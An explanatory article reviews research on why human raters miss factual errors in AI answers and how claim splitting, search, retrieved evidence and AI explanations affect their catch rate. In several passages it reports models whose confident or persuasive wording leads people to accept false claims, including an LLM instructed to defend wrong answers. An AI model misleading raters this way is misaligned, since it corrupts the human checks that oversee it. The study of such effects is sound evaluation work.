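# Tools and procedures that help human raters catch factual errors in AI model outputs

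## Why human raters miss factual errors in AI answers

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent answers that sometimes contain factual errors, meaning statements that reliable evidence contradicts. Unsupported statements, for which a checker finds no evidence either way, are a separate category, although some studies count them as errors too. The companies and researchers who build and test these models depend on people, called raters or annotators, to judge the answers. Many of them are preference raters, who choose the better of two answers or score a single answer, usually without having to check its facts.

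Preference raters often approve answers that contain false statements. These mistakes matter because developers use the ratings to train new models and to decide whether they can trust an AI system to do the grading instead. One response is to give raters a search engine, quotations from sources, the answer split into single claims, or a critique from another AI model. These aids can help raters catch more errors, but help from an AI can also bias their labels towards that AI's mistakes. It is still unclear whether assisted raters set a less biased standard than plain preference ratings.

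### How preference ratings work

Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing LLMs, is the best-known example. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. A visitor types a prompt and receives two answers, labeled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor may continue the conversation before voting for one of the answers, calling it a tie, or rejecting both as bad. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote, and it never requires the visitor to check anything.

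To turn votes into a leaderboard, researchers usually fit a Bradley–Terry model. It gives each AI model a strength $\beta$ and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B)}}$$

Developers also use the ratings to train the LLM. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a second model to predict which answer a rater would pick, then adjust the LLM until the second model scores its answers highly. As a result, the LLM also learns to produce whatever raters reward by accident.

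The third use is checking AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers far more cheaply than paid human raters. Developers run the judge on a set of answer pairs that already have a label they treat as correct (a reference label, or gold label) and count how often the judge's choice matches the label. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) describes this agreement as accuracy on a two-way choice, where random guessing scores about 50%.

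Benchmarks for AI judges usually take their reference labels from human annotators. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this reliance universal, a slight overstatement, since researchers sometimes plant errors in one of two answers and so know the right choice in advance. Human labels are shaky, and the paper cites agreement of only 66% among the annotators of AlpacaFarm and 63% among those of MT-Bench, both widely used datasets. Matching such labels shows that a judge chooses as raters do, so if the raters overlooked a false date, the judge gets credit for overlooking it too.

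### Counting the errors a rater catches

Accuracy is a poor measure when errors are rare. Suppose three raters review a set of answers containing 100 statements, of which 10 are false and 90 are true.

| Rater | False statements marked false (of 10) | True statements marked false (of 90) | Accuracy | Recall | False alarm rate | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
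| Marks only blatant errors | 4 | 1 | 93% | 40% | 1% | 0.50 |
| Marks anything doubtful | 7 | 9 | 88% | 70% | 10% | 0.47 |

If 10% of statements are false, a rater who approves everything is 90% accurate but catches no errors. Measuring recall, the share of real errors that a rater catches, reveals this problem. The false alarm rate, the share of correct statements that a rater wrongly marks as errors, is also needed to detect raters who mark everything false.

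Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of statements on which the rater and the reference label agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. The doubtful rater agrees with the reference on 88 statements and marks 16 as false. Placing those 16 marks at random would give an expected agreement of 0.16 × 0.10 + 0.84 × 0.90 = 0.772, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.772) / (1 − 0.772), or 0.47. For the rater who approves everything, observed and chance agreement are both 0.90, so kappa is zero.

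Kappa can also be misleading, though. The second rater scores slightly higher than the third, despite missing six of the ten errors. Which rater is more useful depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm, and that can't be determined from a single number.

A modest false alarm rate can also make most of a rater's marks wrong. The doubtful rater, for example, is wrong on nine of 16 marks. Real raters can be about this inaccurate. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reviewed 108 error marks that crowdworkers had placed on machine-written text and judged only 45.3% of them correct, although the crowdworkers had passed a qualification task.

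Agreement between raters can look weaker after correcting for chance. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which three experts re-judged 100 votes from a public comparison site for LLMs with web search. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with the original voters 68% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so kappa, which corrects for chance, was about 0.36. The same researchers also compared an LLM with people on the easier task of sorting prompts by type, where kappa was 0.81.

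### What Hosking and colleagues found in 2023

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides an early measurement of the errors that raters miss. It used 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions) from four LLMs of the time and from existing reference texts. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error. Another group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important.

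The researchers then used a Lasso regression, which predicts the score from the error marks and drops predictors that add little, to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller effects. Crowdworkers also marked the factual errors, which somewhat weakens the result. If they missed many errors, the regression would understate how much real errors matter to people.

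In an attention check, raters sometimes saw an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. They correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though irrelevance doesn't make a statement false. Raters seem to let their overall impression of an answer affect how they judge its facts.

The second experiment varied the tone of the answers. Hidden instructions told the models to answer "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", told them to answer authoritatively and persuasively, or did not mention tone. Crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully labelled a subset of 300 examples to estimate the true error rate.

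| Tone of the answer | Share that crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Share that the researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every error the crowdworkers marked had been real, they would have caught about 57% of the errors in cautious answers, 21% in ordinary ones and 9% in assertive ones. The expert figures in the right-hand column are uncertain, because the "experts" were the paper's authors, who concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased, and because 300 examples across five writing styles leave around 60 for each. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is therefore two or three answers, which is no evidence that assertive answers contain more errors. The fall in the crowdworkers' marks, from 7.1% to 2.2%, is based on many more texts.

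No AI helped these raters, but their instructions told them to use Wikipedia or Google. They probably had little time to search. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 for each pair of answers, at a median above £13 an hour, which works out at under three minutes to read two answers and check both for seven kinds of error.

Agreement between raters would not have revealed the problem, because raters who all miss the same errors still agree with one another. In the first experiment, crowdworkers' agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected measure. This was the lowest value for any error type, but the researchers still considered it good.

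More assertive answers also received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues suggest that training on such scores makes models more assertive. They observed that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same quality score. They rightly call this evidence preliminary, because the models differed in other ways.

### Does style still sway raters?

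The LLMs in that study date from 2023, so 20% is not a reliable estimate of a current system's error rate. But newer data suggest that human raters' performance has not changed much.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a comparison site similar to Chatbot Arena that the French government runs. They extended the Bradley–Terry model to predict the winner from differences in formatting, length and vocabulary as well as the strengths of the two AI models. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 11.0% higher odds of winning, and one with a more varied vocabulary had 16.8% higher odds. After the adjustment for style, 36 of 116 models moved by ten or more places in the ranking.

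This association does not prove that voters were fooled, since a longer, better organised answer may really be more complete. When the researchers compared both rankings with outside benchmarks, they found no sign that the adjusted one measured capability better. The study does establish that a model's rank depends partly on presentation, and that the votes alone cannot separate good presentation from good content.

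To establish cause and effect, an experiment has to assign the tone at random, as Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) did in *Critical or Compliant?*. Each of 800 online workers read one AI explanation of a moral judgment about a picture and a short scenario. The researchers had left some explanations clean and edited others to add an invented detail, add a contradiction or remove a step. The workers then judged whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

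Participants caught 66.3% of the invented details and 69.0% of the contradictions, but only 39.4% of the omissions, and they raised false alarms on 15.5% of the error-free explanations. Confident wording cut the odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. It barely changed people's agreement with the AI or their stated trust in it, so asking raters how much they trust an answer would not have detected the effect. The tone estimate pools error-free and flawed explanations, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms. The task also involved no facts about the outside world. Still, the study used random assignment and confirms what the 2023 experiment had suggested about confident prose.

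### Three ways to miss an error

A rater may approve a false statement because they didn't check it, checked but couldn't find the evidence, or were persuaded by its wording. Each cause has a different remedy.

Raters can miss factual errors because they don't read the answers closely or check the sources. *compar:IA* (2026) notes that some users of its site may not read both answers carefully and may go by length, tone or formatting. The votes that Miroyan and colleagues collected provide stronger evidence, because the answers contained links to sources. On roughly 800 conversations, an automated pipeline checked whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. Citations that supported the claim raised an answer's chance of winning (a coefficient of 0.285), but irrelevant citations raised it almost as much (0.273), which suggests that voters did not routinely open the links.

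Raters on other sites do better. *SciArena* (2025) found that voters on its platform for questions about scientific literature clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), human judges penalised answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list. Raters can see that mismatch without opening a source, so the result fits the idea that they penalise faults visible on the page. That idea does not explain the SciArena result as easily. Perhaps people who bring scientific questions to such a site care more about sources, in which case who the raters are matters as much as what they see on screen.

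**The rater could not find the evidence.** Checking is slow even for people who want to do it. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), annotators needed about three minutes to check one claim, even with up to ten candidate web pages already provided. Hosking and colleagues paid raters for the same amount of time to evaluate two whole answers. Professional annotators who could use any fact-checking tool completed about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes, according to *Cheems* (2025).

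Errors are harder to catch in long answers, because one false statement may be surrounded by dozens of true ones. Findeis and colleagues had an LLM write two long factual answers to each prompt, planted errors in one of them, and asked three non-experts to choose between them. The annotators declared a tie in 18% of cases and picked the answer without planted errors in 76.83% of the rest, or about 63% of all pairs. Findeis and colleagues suspect that annotators who cannot spot the one wrong fact judge by writing style instead.

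Raters can miss an error because they believe the AI's wording. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) isolated this cause in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* by forbidding participants to look anything up. People answered questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an LLM that argued for a set position. Some participants had an assistant that was wrong every time. It persuaded them 21% of the time if they learned the correct answer after each conversation, and 48% of the time if they didn't. Without that feedback, it was no less persuasive than an assistant that was always right.

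A live argument of up to five minutes puts more pressure on a person than a finished answer on a screen, and one-line hints persuaded people much less in the same series of experiments. But ordinary preference raters, like participants in the no-feedback condition, don't learn about their mistakes. For example, nobody tells a Chatbot Arena visitor afterwards that the winning answer contained a false claim.

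The gap between crowdworkers and researchers in the 2023 study could come from any mix of these causes, and the data don't show how much each contributed. Each tool or procedure for raters addresses some causes more than others. Raters are more likely to check a claim when they have smaller units of text to judge, more time and better pay. Search engines and retrieved quotations help them find evidence faster. Splitting an answer into separate claims removes the confident prose around them. A critique from an AI model can point raters to a suspect sentence and give them a reason to doubt it, but it is also fluent and confident, and when it is wrong, raters can do worse than they would have done alone.

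## Whether raters check whole answers, sentences or single claims

Anyone setting up factual checking first has to decide whether raters will label the whole answer, each sentence or each atomic claim. An atomic claim is a short statement of one fact that a person can check on its own.

Labelling the whole answer takes the least work. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024), 14 faculty members and graduate students marked 900 LLM answers as containing an error or not. This took 90 hours, about six minutes per answer, on tasks designed so that people could judge objectively whether an answer was wrong. Open-ended answers are harder to sum up in one label. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of medical answers, annotators' accuracy ratings for whole answers correlated at only −0.39 with the share of sections marked as containing an error.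 Some answers with several flawed sections still received good overall ratings.

### From an answer to a score

*Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) describes a detailed procedure for splitting an answer and checking the pieces. Its last steps correct the answer, which isn't necessary for rating. To illustrate the other steps, suppose an LLM answers a question about Marie Curie with three sentences: "Marie Curie moved from Warsaw to Paris in 1891 and married Pierre Curie in 1895. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903, and eight years later she won it again. Her life is an inspiration to every scientist."

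1. Divide the answer into sentences, which ordinary software can do.
2. Extract the atomic claims. The first sentence contains two (the move and the marriage), and so does the second (the two prizes).
3. Restore the missing context, so that each claim makes sense alone. "She" becomes "Marie Curie", "eight years later" becomes "in 1911", and "it" becomes "the Nobel Prize in Physics".
4. Drop whatever nobody can check. The third sentence is an opinion, so it goes.
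5. Find evidence for each remaining claim and label it.
6. Combine the labels into a score.

| Claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie moved from Warsaw to Paris in 1891. | True | Biographies confirm it |
| Marie Curie married Pierre Curie in 1895. | True | Biographies confirm it |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. | True | She shared it with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel |
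| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911. | False | Her 1911 prize was in Chemistry |

If an answer makes four factual claims across two sentences and one claim is false, a rater who checks single claims would score it 75%. A rater who labels sentences would score it 50%, because one of the two sentences contains the error. A rater who labels the whole answer would mark it as containing an error.

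The percentage also depends on how finely someone splits the text. If "moved from Warsaw to Paris" and "moved to Paris in 1891" count as separate claims, the score rises to four out of five, or 80%, although the answer hasn't changed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that "atomic" is subjective. Their example is a sentence saying that Canada is a constitutional monarchy and so has no king, which a rater could check as one claim or two. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both split answers the same way.

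In step 5, the annotators marked whether each piece of evidence supported the claim, partly supported it, refuted it or was irrelevant. They then labelled the claim true, false or lacking enough evidence. The third label separates unsupported claims from factual errors.

The 94 answers contained 311 sentences, which were split into 678 claims, all but 17 of them worth checking. Without a tool, annotators needed about an hour and a half to check a 120-word answer and more than four hours for a 400-word one. A tool that proposed claims and fetched evidence cut the time to 15–30 minutes for answers of 50 to 150 words.

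### FActScore and the case for small units

Labelling LLM answers claim by claim became common after Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, adapted the idea from older research on summaries. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, drafted a list of the facts in each biography, and human annotators revised the list. Other annotators then checked each fact against English Wikipedia and marked it supported, not supported or irrelevant.

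The score of an answer $y$ is the share of its facts, $\mathcal{A}_y$, that a chosen source $\mathcal{C}$ supports:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|} \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } \mathcal{C}]$$

A system's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the questions it answered. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5%. These scores are dated, but the reason for checking small units still holds. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of them mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. A rater who gives such a sentence a single label must either reject its supported facts or approve its unsupported ones.

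The label "not supported" covers more than factual errors. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims by PerplexityAI that had this label. In 13 cases, a single Wikipedia sentence contradicted the claim. In another seven, the annotators had to read the whole page, often to find that it didn't mention something it would have mentioned if the claim were true. Three of the labels were annotators' mistakes.

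Each biography cost about $4 to check. At $15 to $25 an hour, that pays for 10 to 16 minutes of work on the 26 to 41 facts in a typical answer, or well under a minute per fact, compared with about three minutes per claim in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*. Raters could probably check many facts against one Wikipedia article, so answers that draw on scattered sources would cost more to check.

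Facts near the end of a biography were also wrong more often than those near the beginning. Raters who skim the last paragraph therefore skim the part where errors are most common. Working through a list of claims makes them give the end of the answer as much attention as the start.

### Do raters agree more on smaller units?

*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways to rate whether a long summary is faithful to its source. The study used 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical papers. Some raters scored each summary as a whole. Others marked each clause as faithful or not, and the researchers averaged the marks to score the summary. Three people rated each summary under each method.

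On a 100-point scale, raters' scores for the same summary had an average standard deviation of 14.0 points when they rated whole summaries and 7.8 when they rated clauses. The gap was widest for the stories, at 18.5 points compared with 6.8. The summarising systems ranked in the same order under both methods.

Some of this improvement comes from averaging. If two raters each reject one clause out of 20, both give the summary 95%, even if they rejected different clauses. Agreement on individual clauses is more informative. All three raters gave the same label to 82% of clauses from the story summaries and 74% from the biomedical ones. The comparison also used different raters for whole summaries and for clauses. The whole-summary scores for the stories came from an earlier study, and Krishna and colleagues hired new raters to score the biomedical summaries as a whole, so that earlier work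 on clauses would not bias the scores.

They also found that judging a random half of the clauses gave much the same ranking of summaries as judging all of them, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89 (1 would mean an identical order). This saves a good deal of work for someone who only wants to compare systems, but it doesn't suit someone who needs every error labelled, because a random half of the clauses will contain only about half of the errors.

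The largest comparison of sentences with claims is in *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), which used the records of 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymized intensive-care records. Each patient had two accounts of their hospital stay, one by a clinician and one by an LLM. *VeriFact* split every account into sentences and, separately, into claims, which gave 4,182 sentences and 9,108 claims.

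A group of 25 clinicians labelled the statements, with three clinicians marking each one as supported, not supported or not addressed by the patient's other records. The labelling took 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per label.

| Text | Unit | Agreement on all statements | Agreement where at least one clinician chose "not supported" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-written | Claims | 88.5% | 34.0% |
| LLM-written | Sentences | 84.7% | 31.4% |
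| Clinician-written | Claims | 73.3% | 33.2% |
| Clinician-written | Sentences | 66.6% | 32.1% |

Clinicians agreed more often on claims than on sentences, by about four percentage points for LLM-written text and seven for clinician-written text. But splitting sentences into claims can raise agreement without helping anyone find an error. For example, raters may disagree about a sentence that contains three plain facts and a doubtful one. If the sentence is split into four claims, they still disagree about the doubtful one but agree on the other three.

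The right-hand column is closer to what a checker needs, and claims have almost no advantage there. These percentages are bound to be low because the column leaves out every statement that all three clinicians called supported. Even so, they imply that clinicians rarely agreed on which statements were unsupported. When one clinician out of three dissents, only one of the three pairs agrees, or 33%. Chung and colleagues also report 478 statements on which the three labels produced no majority. If their percentages count agreeing pairs, all three clinicians chose "not supported" for fewer than 10% of the 3,402 statements that at least one of them had marked that way.

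Claims had a clearer advantage with the clinicians' own notes. Nearly 20% of the sentences in these notes were fragments, list items, instructions or questions, which no one could label. When an LLM turned the same notes into claims, the share that could not be labeled fell to 0.4%. The drawback is that the LLM decides what a clinician's fragment meant.

### Do smaller units help raters catch more errors?

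For *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) collected 96 LLM summaries of short stories from Reddit and had three groups look for details that misrepresented the story. Freelancers from the site Upwork judged every sentence. Three of the researchers judged each summary as a whole and discussed their disagreements. A third group, also freelancers, judged whole summaries after reading possible errors suggested by GPT-4.

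The researchers then merged the findings, removing the third group's mistaken ones, and counted 60 summaries with at least one real error.

| Raters | Unit | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) | Flawed summaries found, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers | Sentence | 0.85 | 35 (58%) |
| Researchers, who then discussed their labels | Whole summary | 0.27 | 43 (72%) |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions | Whole summary | 0.23 | 50 (83%) |

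Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two raters. The group with by far the highest agreement found the fewest flawed summaries. The third group found the most but also rejected 15 of the 36 sound summaries.

This does not show that whole summaries are the better unit. The researchers knew the subject, cared about the result and discussed their labels, and their findings went directly into the standard used to score them. All three recall figures are also too high, because the 60 errors leave out any that every group missed.

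The same study contains a fairer comparison. Before choosing the sentence method, Subbiah and colleagues asked four Upwork freelancers to label whole summaries, and the group rated 64% of them faithful. The later Upwork freelancers, who worked sentence by sentence, rated 63.5% faithful. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a cheaper crowdwork site, rated 97% of the whole summaries faithful. The result varied much more with who the raters were than with whether they checked summaries or sentences. However, the two Upwork results combined individual votes by different rules, and the two groups may have disagreed about which summaries were flawed despite their similar totals.

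None of these studies randomly assigned raters to check whole answers, sentences or claims and measured the share of errors they caught. Krishna and colleagues came close when they planted errors in story summaries. Raters who judged single clauses without aids were right 93% of the time and took a median of 41 seconds per clause, but no group judged the same summaries as a whole. Such an experiment may exist elsewhere, though research on how much text to check at a time seems to have concentrated on rater agreement and automatic checkers.

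A fair test would give each group of raters the same answers, with known errors, and the same total time, because checking a list of 30 claims takes longer than giving one overall rating and the extra time might itself raise recall. The argument for checking single claims is that a list makes raters consider every fact. That is plausible, particularly for raters who would otherwise skim, but nobody has run a fair test or shown how many more errors a list helps them catch.

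Evidence from automatic checkers doesn't settle the question either. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports no consistent gain from splitting claims into smaller facts, at two to four times the cost. The AI checker in VeriFact matched the clinicians' final labels on 92.7% of LLM-written sentences but only 88.8% of claims, the reverse of the pattern among the clinicians. But an error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a checker approved unsplit statements when the evidence supported only part of them.

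### How splitting an answer goes wrong

When raters check a list of claims, an LLM has usually made the list, and mistakes in it can hide errors in the answer from even a careful rater.

The most common problem is missing context. Raters can't check "It does not have a king", an example from Wang and colleagues, without knowing that "it" is Canada. Adding the wrong context can be worse than adding none, because it can hide an error. In the answer about Marie Curie, "she won it again" refers to the Nobel Prize in Physics. If the splitter rewrites this as "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1911", the false claim becomes a true one, and the answer scores 100%.

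Recent checks suggest that most splits are sound. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found that only one of 410 extracted claims misstated the answer, although 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. *VetScore* (2026), which concerns answers to veterinary questions, found problems in 11 of 120 segments, including five whose meaning had shifted slightly. Correcting the faulty splits changed the affected scores by 0.07 on average, and the average over all 120 segments by only 0.006.

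A splitter could do well on these averages and still alter many of the false statements, because most statements in most answers are true. An LLM might, for example, replace a wrong date with the right one when it writes out the claim. The rater would then approve a true claim that the answer never made. To avoid such "silently corrected paraphrases", the method in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) has the splitter copy claims word for word. This preserves the errors, but it also leaves pronouns such as "she" and "it" unexplained.

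Splitters can also add errors or lose information. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) warns that an LLM may introduce new false statements, some of which survive a filter meant to remove them. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), splitters sometimes drop a person or thing named in the original sentence, and an LLM asked to repair its own split may create new claims that contain several facts.

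Long lists are particularly hard to split into single claims. One LLM-written summary in VeriFact named several tests and then several conditions that the tests had ruled out. The splitter paired tests with conditions and produced the claim that "the transthoracic echocardiogram showed no evidence of orbital cellulitis". An echocardiogram is an ultrasound of the heart, and orbital cellulitis is an infection around the eye. The prompt in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) guards against such pairings by allowing a split only where the parts are independent facts and splitting them wouldn't damage the meaning.

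A simple safeguard is to show raters each claim next to the sentence it came from and let them correct the claim, much as the annotators in FActScore revised the claims InstructGPT drafted. Raters can then see when a claim has lost its context or when the splitter has corrected a mistake in the original sentence.

Checking claims one by one cannot catch an error in how the claims relate, even if the answer was split into claims perfectly. Suppose an answer says that the 1903 Nobel Prize allowed Marie Curie to leave Warsaw for Paris. She won the prize and she left Warsaw for Paris, so both claims pass, but she left 12 years before she won. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark made of such cases. An LLM rewrote summaries of books and television episodes so that each claim stayed correct but the overall story became false.

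A list of claims doesn't show what an answer omits. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that says she lost her place in the line of succession, but not how she regained it and became queen. Every fact in it could be true, which would give it a high FActScore. A system can even raise its score by saying less, so Min and colleagues advise reporting the score together with the number of facts per answer and the share of questions the system declined to answer.

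Finding omissions takes a different kind of check, such as a list of points that a good answer should contain. A person writes the list, and an AI judge sometimes matches it to the answers. Without such a list, raters should reread the whole original answer after labelling the claims, looking for missing information and for false connections between true statements.

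## Giving raters search engines and retrieved evidence

Raters who have a list of single claims to check still need evidence to check them against. The person running the task can let raters search the web, show them passages that software has retrieved, or give them the source an answer cites and ask whether it supports the claim. These set-ups differ in speed and cost. They also test different things, so a label from one can't always replace a label from another.

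### True, or supported by a source?

Suppose an answer falsely claims that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911 and cites a school website with the same mistake. A rater who compares the claim with that page should mark it as supported, but a rater who searches the web should mark it as false. A claim can also be true but unsupported by its source, as when an answer gives the correct year of her move to Paris but cites a page about radium that doesn't mention the move.

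| Set-up | Evidence the rater uses | Question the label answers | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free search | Any page the rater can find | Is the claim true? | The rater finds poor sources or gives up early |
| Retrieved passages | Passages that software picks from a collection, such as Wikipedia | Does this collection support or contradict the claim? | The necessary passage is missing |
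| Cited source | The document behind the answer | Does this document support the claim? | The document itself is wrong |

Checking an answer against its cited source is the right test when the answer only needs to match that source. A summary of a patient's records should match the records, even where a doctor wrote something incorrect. Assessors at TREC, a US programme for evaluating search systems, judge citations this way. But this test misses any factual error that appears in both the source and the answer.

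Checking a claim against retrieved passages can come close to testing whether it is true if the collection is reliable and covers the topic. English Wikipedia, which FActScore uses as its reference, works well for biographies of people with long, well-maintained pages. Free search doesn't restrict raters to a fixed collection, but it depends most on their skill and patience.

### Retrieved passages compared with AI explanations

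*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal et al., 2023) tested whether people check claims better with search results or with an explanation from an AI model. The researchers recruited 80 crowdworkers through Prolific and asked each to judge 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a dataset of statements that people wrote using Wikipedia and intended to fool others. The researchers kept only claims that required at least two Wikipedia sentences to verify or refute.

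Each group of 16 people saw one of the following:

- the claim alone
- the claim and the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that retrieval software ranked as most relevant
- the claim and an explanation by ChatGPT, which had received the same paragraphs and gave a verdict
- the claim and two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that it was true and the other that it was false
- the claim, the paragraphs and the single explanation together

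The ten paragraphs replaced a search engine, and no group wrote its own queries. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, a 2023 model far weaker than current ones, and its verdicts were right for 78% of the claims.

| What raters saw | Accuracy on all claims | Accuracy where ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Ten paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% |
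| One explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | about 69% | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and one explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% |

The two approximate figures are estimates that weight the columns to their right by ChatGPT's 78% accuracy.

Raters who read ChatGPT's explanation were as accurate overall as those who read the retrieved paragraphs, and they took 1.0 minute per claim instead of 2.5. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they were right only 35% of the time, less often than people who saw no evidence. They spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

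Showing both sides reduced this over-reliance. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% when the single explanation was wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% when it was right. Neither the 56% nor the 73% differed significantly from accuracy with paragraphs alone.

Raters most often chose whichever side argued better, and ChatGPT could argue well for a false claim. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers in career wins. The supporting explanation repeated this and the opposing one correctly ranked him fifth, but a rater without the paragraphs had little basis for choosing between them. In other cases, ChatGPT did not follow the instruction to argue the other side, so both explanations reached the same conclusion and raters accepted it.

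Raters given both the paragraphs and an explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim and were not significantly more accurate than raters given the paragraphs alone. The combination may have helped a little overall, since accuracy was 77%, but 16 people per group are too few to detect a difference of a few percentage points. On claims ChatGPT got wrong, raters given both were less accurate than those given only the paragraphs (43% against 54%), although that difference could also be chance.

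Compared with raters who saw the retrieved paragraphs, raters who saw ChatGPT's explanation were 8 points more accurate when ChatGPT was right and 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. The two methods would therefore be equally accurate overall if the AI were right about 70% of the time. If people rely on newer models in the same way, explanations would now produce higher overall accuracy. However, the raters' remaining mistakes would mostly be the AI's mistakes, so their labels would be a poor test of a similar AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger model and real chatbot answers, and also found that evidence without a verdict helped raters most.

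The ten retrieved paragraphs contained every sentence needed to judge the claim in only 81.5% of cases. When something was missing, raters in every group that saw evidence were less accurate, and ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 67.6%. Raters' average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when they were wrong, so asking them how sure they are wouldn't reliably identify claims with missing evidence.

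### Checking answers against one document

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied people checking only whether entries in a dataset matched the documents an AI had extracted them from. The 162 participants, also from Prolific, reviewed AI answers about three news articles on saving endangered animals. Each article had five entries, such as the study's location or main finding. The researchers had an LLM write plausible wrong answers and used them for about 30% of the entries.

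One group could open the full article as a PDF. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer and the entry's name according to BM25, a standard search-ranking formula that gives more weight to distinctive shared words. The last group saw an LLM's explanation of the answer.

Irons and colleagues printed each group's overall accuracy and the share of answers it accepted, and together these give an estimate of recall. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, recall $r$ is

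$$r = \frac{0.3 + \text{accuracy} - \text{acceptance}}{0.6}$$

For the full article, this is (0.3 + 0.857 − 0.715) / 0.6, or 74%. The same assumption gives the share of correct answers that raters rejected.

| What raters saw | Seconds per correct judgment | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (estimate) | Correct answers rejected (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
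| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
| LLM explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 41% | 2% |

The differences in accuracy were small enough to be chance. But raters with the explanation caught far fewer wrong answers than either of the other groups, a highly significant difference. Their accuracy stayed up because they rarely rejected a correct answer. A comparison of the three methods on accuracy and speed alone would have favored the explanation, even though raters who had it missed more than half of the errors.

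This was a hard test for the AI because the researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but had instructed the LLM to justify the answer. The LLM sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway, but presumably often defended one. An LLM that was checking for errors would probably mislead people less. The result is more relevant to a chatbot that defends its own answer when a rater asks about it.

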